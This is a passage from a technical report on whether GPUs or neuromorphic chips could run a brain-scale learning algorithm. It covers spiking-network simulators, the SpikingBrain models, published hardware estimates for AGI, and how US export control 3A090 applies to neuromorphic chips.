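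*A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) explains how to generate random connections quickly for sparse networks. The program can draw the distance to the next target at random instead of testing every possible target, which would waste nearly all its work. If one connection in ten exists, the average distance is 10, so the program makes about a tenth as many draws. But each draw needs a logarithm, which is fairly slow on a GPU.

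With this method, Knight and Nowotny (2021) simulated a macaque monkey's visual cortex on one GPU, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Storing the synapses alone at 32 bits each would have taken 97 gigabytes, more than an H100 holds. According to *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*, the single GPU outperformed a cluster of ordinary processors on this model.

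*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea at a much larger scale, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from ARM processors rather than GPUs. It also took advantage of the time spikes take to travel in the brain, a property that suits ordinary machines. The average delay in the model was about 76 steps, so the program could gather many spikes into one packet and send them early. Grouping spikes helped because the average message was only 357 bytes, while network links come close to full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. However, some spikes had a delay of just one step and had to be sent immediately.

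Generating connections instead of storing them keeps the sparse wiring and the spikes but not what the network learns. The generator always returns the original weight, so a program has to record any change separately. A network that learns might still benefit from generating only the targets. In the format used earlier, a connection takes one byte for its weight and four for its target, so storing only the weight would cut storage to a fifth. This would work only if learning never rewired the network and a random rule could describe the wiring.

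### Local learning rules on GPUs

All the trained networks described so far in this section use some form of backpropagation. Researchers have also run more brain-like rules on GPUs.

In 2020, Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues introduced e-prop, a learning rule for recurrent spiking networks. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of how its recent activity affected the receiving neuron. At each step, the rule multiplies this trace by an error signal sent to that neuron and changes the connection's weight accordingly, so the network never has to replay its history backwards.

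Whether that saves memory depends on the length of the task. The example network has 10 million connections, so four-byte traces take 40 megabytes. Backpropagation also needs 40 megabytes to store 1,000 steps. If backpropagation stores one number per neuron at each step and e-prop stores one per connection, e-prop saves memory only if a sequence has more steps than each neuron has connections.

The traces also undo much of the benefit of sparse spikes. Delivering the spikes moves only 50 kilobytes per step, but a simple program also reads and writes every trace, which moves 80 megabytes and takes about 24 microseconds on an H100. For the simplest neurons, a program can avoid most of this traffic by calculating each trace from one number for the sender and one for the receiver. Otherwise, every copy in a batch needs its own traces, even if the copies share weights, and the traces for 256 copies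 take up about 10 gigabytes.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The units adjust their activity over many rounds to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight then changes according to the error at one end and the activity at the other. This is mostly dense matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well, but predictive coding needs more of it than backpropagation does. If a network takes 20 rounds to settle and each round needs two multiplications per layer, one weight update takes about 41 multiplications per layer, compared with three for backpropagation.

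Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, lets the network settle twice, first freely and then with the output nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the activity of the two neurons it connects differs between the first settled state and the second. The standard version needs connections of equal strength in both directions, which brains don't generally have. A GPU has to calculate each round of settling in order, whereas a suitable analogue circuit would settle by itself, so the case for special hardware is stronger for equilibrium propagation than for predictive coding.

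Published networks trained with these rules are small. The original e-prop work covered speech recognition and Atari games. In 2022, Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke used a form of equilibrium propagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though on simple image tasks. All of these networks are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. A GPU can run all three rules, so hardware is not the only obstacle. It is unclear whether the rules would work at that size on any machine.

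### SpikingBrain

The largest test of the GPU-friendly approach is SpikingBrain, from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Pan and colleagues built models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, using hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They converted an existing open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it further on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what they estimate training from scratch would take.

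The conversion replaced most of the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text, with linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Linear attention instead keeps a single table of fixed size. With each token, it shrinks the table's existing values slightly and adds new information. This update has the same multiply-and-add form as the scan example, so a GPU can process long stretches of text at once during training.

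Training the smaller model used 23.4% of the MetaX GPUs' peak arithmetic capacity, close to the 25.8% the team measured on NVIDIA's A800. The sparse matrix programs described earlier reached around 1% of an H100's peak, so reshaping the algorithm clearly made it better suited to the chip. Some of that improvement comes from removing brain-like features. The team trained the models with backpropagation, the weights stay fixed when the models are in use, and the main test results come from versions that use ordinary numbers instead of spikes.

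On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-weight model scored 65.8, compared with 74.2 for the Qwen model it was converted from. The 76-billion-weight model scored 73.6, and Qwen scored 75.3 under the same test software. The larger model uses 12 billion weights per token and Qwen uses 7 billion, so the conversion didn't improve accuracy for the amount of computation.

The team added the spikes afterwards, using a calibration that took about an hour and a half on one GPU for the smaller model. Average scores fell by one to two points. Pan and colleagues report 69% sparsity, but that figure counts empty time slots. Only 18.4% of the channels sent no spikes at all, so a neuromorphic chip would still have to fetch more than 80% of the weights for each token.

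The most striking speed gain comes mainly from linear attention and has little to do with spikes. On H100s, the 7-billion-parameter model began answering a one-million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. The team's figure of more than 100 times for four million tokens is an extrapolation. Linear attention is also known to be worse at recalling specific details from a long text.

A 5-billion-weight successor has separate versions for the two kinds of hardware. Pan and colleagues converted it from a newer Qwen model in under 7,000 GPU-hours on A100s, and it kept more than 95% of that model's average performance on general tests. The neuromorphic version uses spikes, and the team assessed it only in simulation. The GPU version gets its speed without spikes, using 8-bit numbers instead. It began answering a 250,000-token prompt 2.52 times faster and lost 0.24% in accuracy.

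### Adding sparse hardware to ordinary processors

Scheffler kept the spiking algorithm and adapted the processor to it. On an ordinary core, adding up the weights for a neuron's incoming spikes takes seven instructions per spike. Only the addition is useful work. The other instructions read the position of the next spike, locate and fetch the matching weight, and return to the start of the loop.

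Scheffler added a small unit called a stream extension, which reads the list of spike positions and fetches the weights by itself. A second feature repeats the addition without further loop instructions. With both, the core executes one instruction per spike.

He tested the design on an image-recognition network in a detailed simulation of eight small cores. Use of the arithmetic units rose from 9.3% to 52%. The network ran 5.5 times faster and used 3.3 times less energy, even though the cores drew more power while they worked. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers made it another 1.7 times faster and reduced its energy use by the same factor. Most of the remaining inefficiency came from setting up each stream and from cores trying to use the same part of memory at once. Layers with few inputs gained least because their streams were short relative to the setup time.

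He also compared one layer of the network, run for 500 time steps, with published neuromorphic designs. The 8-bit version took 217 milliseconds and was 2.4 times faster than Intel's first Loihi. The fastest design, LSMCore, was 4.7 times faster than Scheffler's but used 4.4 times as much energy.

The comparison favours his design because he assumed a 12-nanometre process, while LSMCore's figures are for a 40-nanometre one. That difference alone could account for much of the energy gap. LSMCore has an advantage too, since it uses simpler 4-bit arithmetic. The test also covered only a trained network that wasn't learning. Still, the comparison shows that a general-purpose core with a modest addition can compete with chips designed for spikes. The same extension speeds up other sparse calculations, including some used in physics and control, so a manufacturer could sell it without waiting for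 brain-like AI. Scheffler's group has already built it into a 432-core chip.

### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only after GPUs, built for video games, turned out to be good at matrix multiplication. She warns that trying anything different becomes more expensive as chips become more specialised for today's networks, so researchers may abandon an idea that would have worked on another machine.

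SpikingBrain fits her description. Its designers dropped the leak and the hard reset largely because these features trained badly at scale and didn't suit GPUs. No experiment has shown that a human-level learner could learn without them. Poor results from spiking networks on GPUs are therefore weak evidence against brain-like algorithms in general.

The usual reply is that companies build chips for algorithms that prove useful. Google designed its first AI chip after neural networks had proved valuable in its products, and NVIDIA added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, five years after a network trained on two gaming cards won a major image-recognition contest. The same could happen on a smaller scale with brain simulation. *Researchers Demo "Almost Unlimited" Brain Simulations Running at Supercomputer Speed* quotes Knight and Nowotny suggesting that neuromorphic hardware be built around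 generated connections, which Loihi 2 already supports.

This reply assumes that someone can show an algorithm is useful before the right chip exists. Whether they can depends on how much computing the algorithm needs. Suppose GPUs ran a brain-like learner at a hundredth of the efficiency of an ideal chip. If the learner needed the equivalent of one GPU on ideal hardware, which is close to Byrnes's guess, a laboratory could demonstrate it with 100 GPUs. If it needed the equivalent of 10,000, the demonstration would take a million GPUs, and few would pay for that to test an unproven idea.

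## What hardware would a brain-scale learner need?

Published estimates range from one gaming GPU to as many as a million data-centre GPUs, and most of the disagreement is about memory. The brain's knowledge would fit on one GPU if it compresses as well as the lowest estimate assumes, but the weights would fill more than a thousand GPUs if a program has to store every synapse. Choosing neuromorphic chips instead of GPUs changes the estimate far less than these assumptions about memory do. All these figures are extrapolations from the brain, because nobody has the algorithm.

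### Byrnes's estimate of the computation

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates the hardware needed to run an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Assuming engineers have already spent a few years making the program efficient, he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed.

He treats the brain as an upper limit because he doubts that a well-designed program would need more computation than a brain does. In an earlier report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and that a spike passes through each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations each time. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations per second.

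Byrnes estimates that a brain-scale learner would need at most 100 trillion operations per second. He thinks 100 trillion is the better estimate of the number of synapses, and that one operation per spike is enough. In one model he finds plausible, a cluster of about ten synapses triggers a response only if all ten receive spikes together, which a program can check with simple logic. The RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, does 83 trillion operations per second, close to his upper limit.

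Byrnes expects the real requirement to be lower still, because simulating neurons to run the brain's algorithm would be wasteful. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes guesses that programming the algorithm directly would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 100, though he says he has no justification for that number.

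### How much the brain stores

Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much knowledge of things like vocabulary and celebrity gossip as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. A person who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

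This is roughly 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes explains the low figure by noting that synapses compute as well as store information. A fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses in a brain, while a program could store it once and look it up each time. Many small patches of the visual cortex also probably learn to detect edges separately, while a program could learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

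The RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough for human-speed thought. He also suspects that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any moment, because people often need a reminder before they recall something.

The result depends heavily on the guess that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much knowledge as a person. If it held only as much as one person, the same method would give a terabyte. A commenter called hold_my_fish objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes a 2022 language model already has all the capacity that human-level language needs.

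Byrnes corrected the post in June 2024 after another commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes worked out that the compressed text might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more, so he raised his limit for the whole brain to 100 gigabytes. He kept his 75%, saying his estimate already allowed for the change. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a single card would now be enough only if the memory actually needed were less than a quarter of his limit.

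His other correction, which may matter more for a learner, is that he had not distinguished the useful information in a network from the capacity it needs in order to learn. He now suggests that the cortex may keep track of a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. Engineers can discard this extra material after training a network, but a brain-like learner would need to keep it because it never stops learning. Byrnes replies that fewer than 1% of the spikes passing through synapses would involve these hypotheses, so the rest could use a small compressed copy of the main beliefs. The machine would still have to store the full set, but slower, cheaper memory might be enough for data it rarely uses.

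### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain efficiency, replied that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication. He wrote that the cortex is at least ten times sparser than a dense matrix, so a dense version would have 1,000 trillion weights, most of them zero. Updating it 100 times a second would take 100,000 trillion operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

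That is a worst case, because a GPU can store lists of connections instead of a dense matrix. Byrnes's figure of 83 trillion operations per second is also for the card's general-purpose cores, which don't need dense matrices. Cannell's point about memory bandwidth is stronger. If each operation needs one byte from memory, 100 trillion operations per second need 100 terabytes per second of bandwidth. An RTX 4090 supplies about one terabyte per second, so Cannell concluded that a single brain-sized network would need 100 of these cards.

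Byrnes's answer depends on the network being much smaller than the number of synapses suggests. But shrinking the memory doesn't by itself reduce the number of operations. To do 100 trillion operations per second on one RTX 4090, the program would have to use each byte it fetched from memory about 100 times. It could do this with a shared edge detector, which it could fetch once and apply all over an image, but not with knowledge it used in only one place at a time. Byrnes's estimate therefore fits one GPU only if the compressed algorithm reuses its weights heavily, as ordinary neural networks do, or needs far fewer operations than his upper limit.

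Cannell accepts that the brain probably stores much less than 100 terabytes of information. He argues that the brain uses a large, sparse network because that saves computation, and that compressing the network would make it slower to run. For example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene compactly in a small neural network, but it must run the whole network to find the colour of one point. A lookup table takes more space but gives the colour in a few steps.

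Byrnes used GPT-3 to test the idea that the brain's large network exists to save computation. If it did, he argued, the brain should need fewer operations than GPT-3, but it appears to need ten times more. He estimated that GPT-3 takes about 300 billion operations to process one token forwards and backwards, while a tenth of the cortex, at his upper limit, would do 3 trillion in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought.

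The test is too rough to be conclusive. The usual count for a forward and backward pass is six operations per weight, or about a trillion for GPT-3, which reduces the tenfold difference to threefold. In his own estimate, Cannell found the two roughly equal within the uncertainty. He added that people learn language from perhaps a hundredth of the data, so the brain may use its extra synapses to learn from fewer examples.

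Cannell thinks the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency, largely because a synapse stores a weight and uses it in the same place. He still expects the first AGIs to run on GPUs, about 1,000 for each brain-sized network, and neuromorphic hardware to replace them later. He and Byrnes agree that GPUs could run a brain-scale learner, but their estimates of how many it would need differ by a factor of about a thousand.

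### An engineer's count of 960 GPUs

Another commenter under Byrnes's post, a computer engineer who works on AI accelerators, started from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. That makes 68 trillion weights, which take up 68 terabytes at one byte each. The engineer assumed the machine uses every weight 1,000 times a second, which requires 68,000 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of 17 H100s.

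Since real programs run below peak speed, the engineer allowed for two or three servers with 16 cards each. Three servers have 3.8 terabytes of memory, about a twentieth of what is needed to store the weights. Multiplying the 48 cards by 20 gave 960 A100s, which would cost about $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the rest of the hardware.

This count leaves out bandwidth. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reads about 2 terabytes per second, so 960 of them would take about 35 milliseconds to read all 68 terabytes once. If the machine had to use every weight each millisecond, it would run about 35 times slower than a brain. It could keep up if it read only the weights of neurons that had just fired. The engineer later conceded that an AGI probably wouldn't need exactly this much memory, and suggested loading specialised networks only when a task needed them.

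### Capacity and bandwidth

The number of GPUs has to satisfy two limits:

GPUs to hold the weights = synapses × bytes per synapse ÷ memory per GPU

GPUs to read them = synapses × uses per second × bytes per synapse ÷ bandwidth per GPU

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If a learner has 100 trillion synapses and each takes one byte, storing them requires 1,250 H100s. Reading every synapse once a second requires the bandwidth of only about 30. An H100 can read its whole memory about 42 times a second, so memory capacity is the tighter limit unless the learner uses its average synapse more often than that.

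Irregular memory access increases the number of GPUs needed to read the weights. The sparse matrix programs described earlier reached about 11% to 13% of the H100's peak bandwidth. At that rate, reading the weights would take 225 to 270 GPUs, still far fewer than the number needed to hold them. Bandwidth would become the tighter limit only if a program reached less than 2.4% of the peak. Cannell's 100 gaming cards could supply enough bandwidth if they ran at their peak rate, but they would hold only 2.4 terabytes in total.

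The table shows how many chips each memory estimate implies. The counts are based on the 13.6 megabytes available to programmers on each SpiNNaker2 chip and the maximum of about 16.8 megabytes for synapses on each Loihi 2 chip.

| What the learner stores | Memory | H100s to hold it | H100s to read it once a second | SpiNNaker2 chips to hold it | Loihi 2 chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
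| 100 billion bits (Byrnes, 2023) | 12.5 GB | 1 | 1 | 920 | 750 |
| Byrnes's corrected limit | 100 GB | 2 | 1 | 7,400 | 6,000 |
| One bit per synapse | 12.5 TB | 157 | 4 | 920,000 | 750,000 |
| One byte per synapse | 100 TB | 1,250 | 30 | 7.4 million | 6 million |
| One byte plus a four-byte address | 500 TB | 6,250 | 150 | 37 million | 30 million |

The one-byte row applies if a rule can regenerate the wiring, so that the machine stores only the weights. If the machine also has to store where each connection goes, it needs the memory in the last row.

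The memory needed grows 8,000-fold between Byrnes's first estimate and one byte per synapse. Changing the type of chip has a much smaller effect on power, and the effect is the opposite of what the small tests would suggest. At 700 watts each, 1,250 H100s would draw about 0.9 megawatts, while the 7.4 million SpiNNaker2 chips would draw about 1.7 megawatts even with every core asleep. Newer manufacturing would reduce the SpiNNaker2 figure, but the comparison shows how much power a neuromorphic design uses to keep all its weights in SRAM. A huge network that is nearly always silent needs a lot of storage and very little arithmetic, so low-power storage can save more power than efficient spikes.

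### Traffic between chips

A brain-scale learner would have to send spikes between chips, unlike a learner that fits on one GPU. At one byte per synapse, it would need 1,250 H100s to hold the brain's 86 billion neurons, with about 69 million on each.

Suppose each neuron fires once a second and connects to about 1,160 others at random. Its targets would be spread across about 760 GPUs. If each spike sends one 8-byte message to each of those GPUs, every GPU would have to send more than 400 gigabytes per second. In a typical H100 cluster, each GPU has a network link that carries about 50 gigabytes per second. The traffic would just fit if neurons fired once every ten seconds. It would also fit if the wiring were local enough that each spike went to only ten other GPUs, which would reduce the traffic to about 5.5 gigabytes per second.

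Neuromorphic machines have the same difficulty. A cube of 6 million Loihi 2 chips would be about 180 chips wide, and a message between two random chips would pass through about 180 others. With the same random wiring, each chip would have to carry about 24 gigabytes per second, nearly six times the average capacity per chip in Hala Point. The load would be lower if the routers could combine messages heading the same way.

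A comment under *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives a geometric reason for limited memory bandwidth. A flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, but its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge. Doubling both the length and width of a chip therefore gives it four times the arithmetic but only twice the connections. Neuromorphic chips are flat too, so they face the same limit.

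### The added load of learning

A learner must write synaptic weights as well as read them. If it changes a synapse each time a spike passes through, the number of H100s needed for bandwidth doubles from 30 to 60. Storing a one-byte trace of recent activity for each synapse would raise the number of H100s needed for memory from 1,250 to 2,500, and higher-precision weights would raise it further.

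The learning rule also has to avoid updating every synapse at every step, because reading and writing 100 trillion one-byte traces each millisecond would take about 60,000 H100s. A program can usually wait until a synapse's next spike arrives and then calculate how far its trace has faded.

Some researchers think learning needs much more computation than Byrnes allows. In a response to him, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) estimated about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, assuming that each small compartment of a neuron has roughly ten interacting variables that change about 100 times a second. He says the figure would be much lower if the machine only had to use what it had learned. His learning estimate comes to 100,000 trillion operations per second for 100 trillion synapses. These calculations aren't matrix multiplications, so they would run on the H100's general-purpose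 cores and need about 1,700 GPUs, which is close to the number needed to store the synapses.

Training also takes time. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. He contrasts this with a claim, apparently based on language models, that the ratio for AI may be several hundred million. But a machine that runs at human speed would need 20 years to go through 20 years of experience. To finish in one year, it would have to run 20 times faster, or several copies would have to learn in parallel and pool what they learned. His later guess that one gaming GPU could train an AGI is therefore a stronger claim than his estimate for running one.

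The 1,250 H100s that hold the one-byte network have about 40 times the bandwidth that one copy needs. If communication between them were fast enough, they could run about 40 copies with shared weights, or one copy faster than real time. This is partly why Cannell expects the first brain-sized networks to run as a population of about 1,000 agents. But if each agent learned separately, each would need its own 100 terabytes of memory.

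### Evidence from large simulations

In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer built from ordinary processors. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which helped lead the project, says the simulation had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute.

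The human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses. If simulation time grew in proportion and Fugaku had enough memory, it would take about 34 hours to simulate one second of a human brain.

That would be a poor estimate for a learner, because most of the computation went into biological detail. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) explains that the program represents each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments, and the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* adds that it tracks voltages and flows of ions within them. GeekWire (2025) puts Fugaku's speed at more than 400 quadrillion calculations per second. If the simulation had used the whole machine at that speed, it would have performed about 500 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, whereas Byrnes allows one.

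Knight and Nowotny's macaque simulation had almost as many synapses as the mouse model but needed only one GPU, though it ran far slower than real time. The number of synapses is therefore a poor guide to the hardware a simulation needs unless one also knows how detailed the neurons are and whether the machine stores the connections.

CerebroSim, which also generated its connections, shows that conventional machines can exchange spikes in a network the size of a human brain. But it had no learned weights to store, and storing such weights accounts for most of the hardware in the table above.

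### Are conventional chips structurally unfit?

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that GPUs are the wrong kind of machine for emulating a brain. It claims that wiring, memory bandwidth and energy are barriers that better GPUs will overcome only slowly.

The preprint estimates that a brain-scale learner would need 4.8 petabytes per second of bandwidth, about 1,400 times that of an H100. It gets this figure by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 connections, one spike per second and 8 bytes per update. Those numbers imply 600 trillion synapses, but the preprint uses about 100 trillion elsewhere, which would reduce the requirement to the bandwidth of about 240 H100s.

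The preprint also compares the whole brain with one GPU and estimates how many years memory bandwidth would take to catch up, but companies routinely connect thousands of GPUs. It reasonably adds that scattered memory access may reach only 1% to 10% of peak bandwidth, which would multiply the number of GPUs needed by 10 to 100.

The wiring argument starts from a real difference between the brain, which can run its connections through three dimensions, and a chip, which is mostly flat. From this, the preprint derives a number of extra data movements that depends on the sixth root of the neuron count. It gives the sixth root of 86 billion as 660, but the correct value is about 66, so the result is ten times too high. The preprint also treats the derived total for each time step as the number for each neuron and multiplies it by 10 billion. Its figure of 46,000 trillion extra movements per second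 is therefore unreliable.

The preprint's energy calculation assumes that an H100 does about 10 trillion operations per second at 700 watts. The chip's rated speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic is about 100 times higher, but a sparse network couldn't reach it. The memory limit calculated earlier would restrict an H100 to 670 billion synaptic operations per second. At that rate, 100 trillion operations per second would take about 150 GPUs and 105 kilowatts. Fitting the weights in GPU memory at one byte each would raise this to 1,250 GPUs and nearly 900 kilowatts. Both figures fall within the preprint's wide range of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it is far more efficient on any of these estimates, although the preprint's derivation is weak.

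The preprint concedes that its barriers are "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs" and that 10,000 to a million GPUs could overcome them. AI companies already operate clusters within that range. Its objection to GPUs is therefore about cost, and it applies only to emulating the brain's network directly, not to the kind of compressed algorithm Byrnes has in mind. The preprint proposes using stacked neuromorphic chips joined by optical links instead. This hardware doesn't exist yet, and the first version would have a billion neurons, about 1% of the brain's total.

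## Do US export controls cover neuromorphic chips?

The main US export control on AI chips covers neural processors, but only those that can do dense arithmetic very fast. None of the neuromorphic chips described earlier falls under it, although IBM's NorthPole comes close. A much older entry on the control list covers "neural computers" of any speed, and as written it could apply to chips that learn, such as Loihi 2. There is little public evidence on whether BIS applies it that way.

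### What 3A090 controls

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists four combinations of speed and density, any one of which brings a chip under 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
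| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Total processing performance (TPP) is twice a chip's theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the inputs. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in length, the longer length is used. The formula doubles the number of MACs because datasheets count each one as two operations. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

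To calculate a chip's TPP, exporters have to add up all its processing units and use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims. If the chip handles several number formats, they use whichever gives the highest TPP. If it handles both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts. This excludes the doubled speeds that NVIDIA advertises for its GPUs on matrices in which half the numbers are zero. It also excludes the main advantage of an event-driven chip, which is that it skips most of the computation.

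In October 2023, BIS introduced performance density, which, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, replaced a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Performance density makes it harder to escape the control by shrinking a chip. If NVIDIA made an H100 a quarter of the size, its TPP would fall to about 4,000, but its performance density would stay the same, so 3A090.a would still cover it. At a tenth of the size, its TPP would be about 1,580 and it would escape the control. BIS presumably accepted this because a dense network runs less efficiently when split across many small chips, but neuromorphic engineers build their machines from many small chips anyway.

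3A090 also exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A neuromorphic chip for robots or hearing aids could therefore be many times faster than any existing one and remain exempt. At a TPP of 4,800 or more, the entry applies whatever the chip's market, though exporters may be able to use licence exception NAC or ACA. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes thinks could probably run a human-level AGI, is just over the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300.

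A note to the entry lists the types of chip it includes, among them neural processors, in-memory processors, co-processors and chips designed for a single application, so a manufacturer can't avoid the entry by calling its product something other than a GPU. Neuromorphic chips clearly belong on that list. Those that aren't covered are excluded because their multiply-accumulate (MAC) rate is low.

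### Where existing chips fall

NVIDIA's H100 does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each, which is close to the calculated figure. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

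SpiNNaker2 has 152 cores with 64 MAC units each. If every unit does one 8-bit MAC per cycle at 300 MHz, the chip does about 2.9 trillion MACs per second, which gives a TPP of 47. The ARM processors would add about 3 if each could do one 32-bit MAC per cycle. The total of about 50 is roughly a thirtieth of the lowest limit in the entry.

Performance density can't be calculated for SpiNNaker2, because the formula divides TPP by the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors. SpiNNaker2's 22-nanometre process uses planar transistors, so that area is zero. The entry has no rule for this case, but that would matter only for a planar chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

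NorthPole comes much closer to being covered. It performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of exactly 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in the entry. But a chip with that TPP is covered only if its performance density is at least 3.2, and NorthPole's is only 2 because its die measures about 800 square millimetres. If IBM used a newer process to fit the same design into 500 square millimetres and sold it for data centres, 3A090.b would apply. At 270 square millimetres or less, 3A090.a would apply instead. A version of the present size that ran 50% faster would also fall under 3A090.b.

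Calculating an exact TPP for Loihi 2 requires its peak rate for dense MACs, which Intel does not list. The nearest figure is for Hala Point, the machine with 1,152 of these chips. Intel advertised it at up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on ordinary neural networks, or about 17 trillion per chip. That would give each chip a TPP of about 140, but Intel measured the rate on a network with most of its connections removed, so it isn't a dense rate.

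Memory bandwidth gives a rough upper limit on TPP instead. Each Loihi 2 chip can read about 14 terabytes per second. If it read only 8-bit weights and used each one once, it could do 14 trillion MACs per second. Its TPP would be about 220, or 890 if the exporter had to count the 32-bit numbers that its messages can carry. Both figures are well below 1,600, so performance density doesn't matter, however small the die.

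| Chip | TPP | Die area counted | Performance density | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 mm² | about 19 | yes, 3A090.a |
| NorthPole | 1,600 | 800 mm² | 2 | no |
| Loihi 2 | unknown, probably below 900 | 31 mm² | unknown | almost certainly not |
| SpiNNaker2 | about 50 | none | undefined | no |

These figures are estimates from published specifications. A manufacturer's own tests could give somewhat different numbers, which would matter most for IBM's NorthPole. Even so, NorthPole would need a 50% higher TPP or a much smaller die for the entry to apply.

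### Chips that only add

In 3A090, a MAC is D = A × B + C. A purely spiking chip only adds weights to running totals, so it computes D = A + C. Under a literal reading of 3A090, such a chip would have a TPP of zero because it does no MACs.

BIS could answer that a spike is a one-bit number. The chip would then multiply the weight by 1 whenever a spike arrives, and each synaptic operation would count as a MAC. This reading is possible because the definition sets no minimum length for the inputs. With 8-bit weights, the bit length would be 8, because the formula uses the longer input.

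Even on that reading, the thresholds are very high for a sparse network. A chip with 8-bit weights would reach the lowest threshold, a TPP of 1,600, at 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, which is Byrnes's upper limit for an entire human brain. A single chip that could handle all of a brain's synaptic operations in real time would therefore only just reach that threshold, and 3A090 would cover it only if its die were 500 square millimetres or smaller.

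An H100 has about ten times the hypothetical chip's TPP. But when an H100 runs a large sparse network from HBM, memory bandwidth limits it to about 670 billion synaptic operations per second, as calculated earlier. The hypothetical chip would run the same network about 150 times faster. TPP is a reasonable guide to how quickly a chip can train a language model, but it could rank chips in the wrong order for a sparse, brain-like learner.

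### Analogue chips

Analogue chips raise a different problem, because 3A090 applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units". In BrainScaleS-2, the neurons and synapses are analogue circuits, and the digital parts are mainly small processors that run the learning rules. If only those processors count towards TPP, the chip's TPP is very low.

The note that names in-memory processors could be read as covering analogue chips. Many in-memory processors store weights as electrical properties of the memory cells and do their multiplication by adding up currents, which is analogue computing. But others are digital, so the note would still make sense if it covered only those. If a company advertises its analogue chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, BIS could more easily argue that the advertised rate should count. It is unclear from the text whether analogue chips are covered,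 and engineers would still have to decide how many bits to assign to a voltage.

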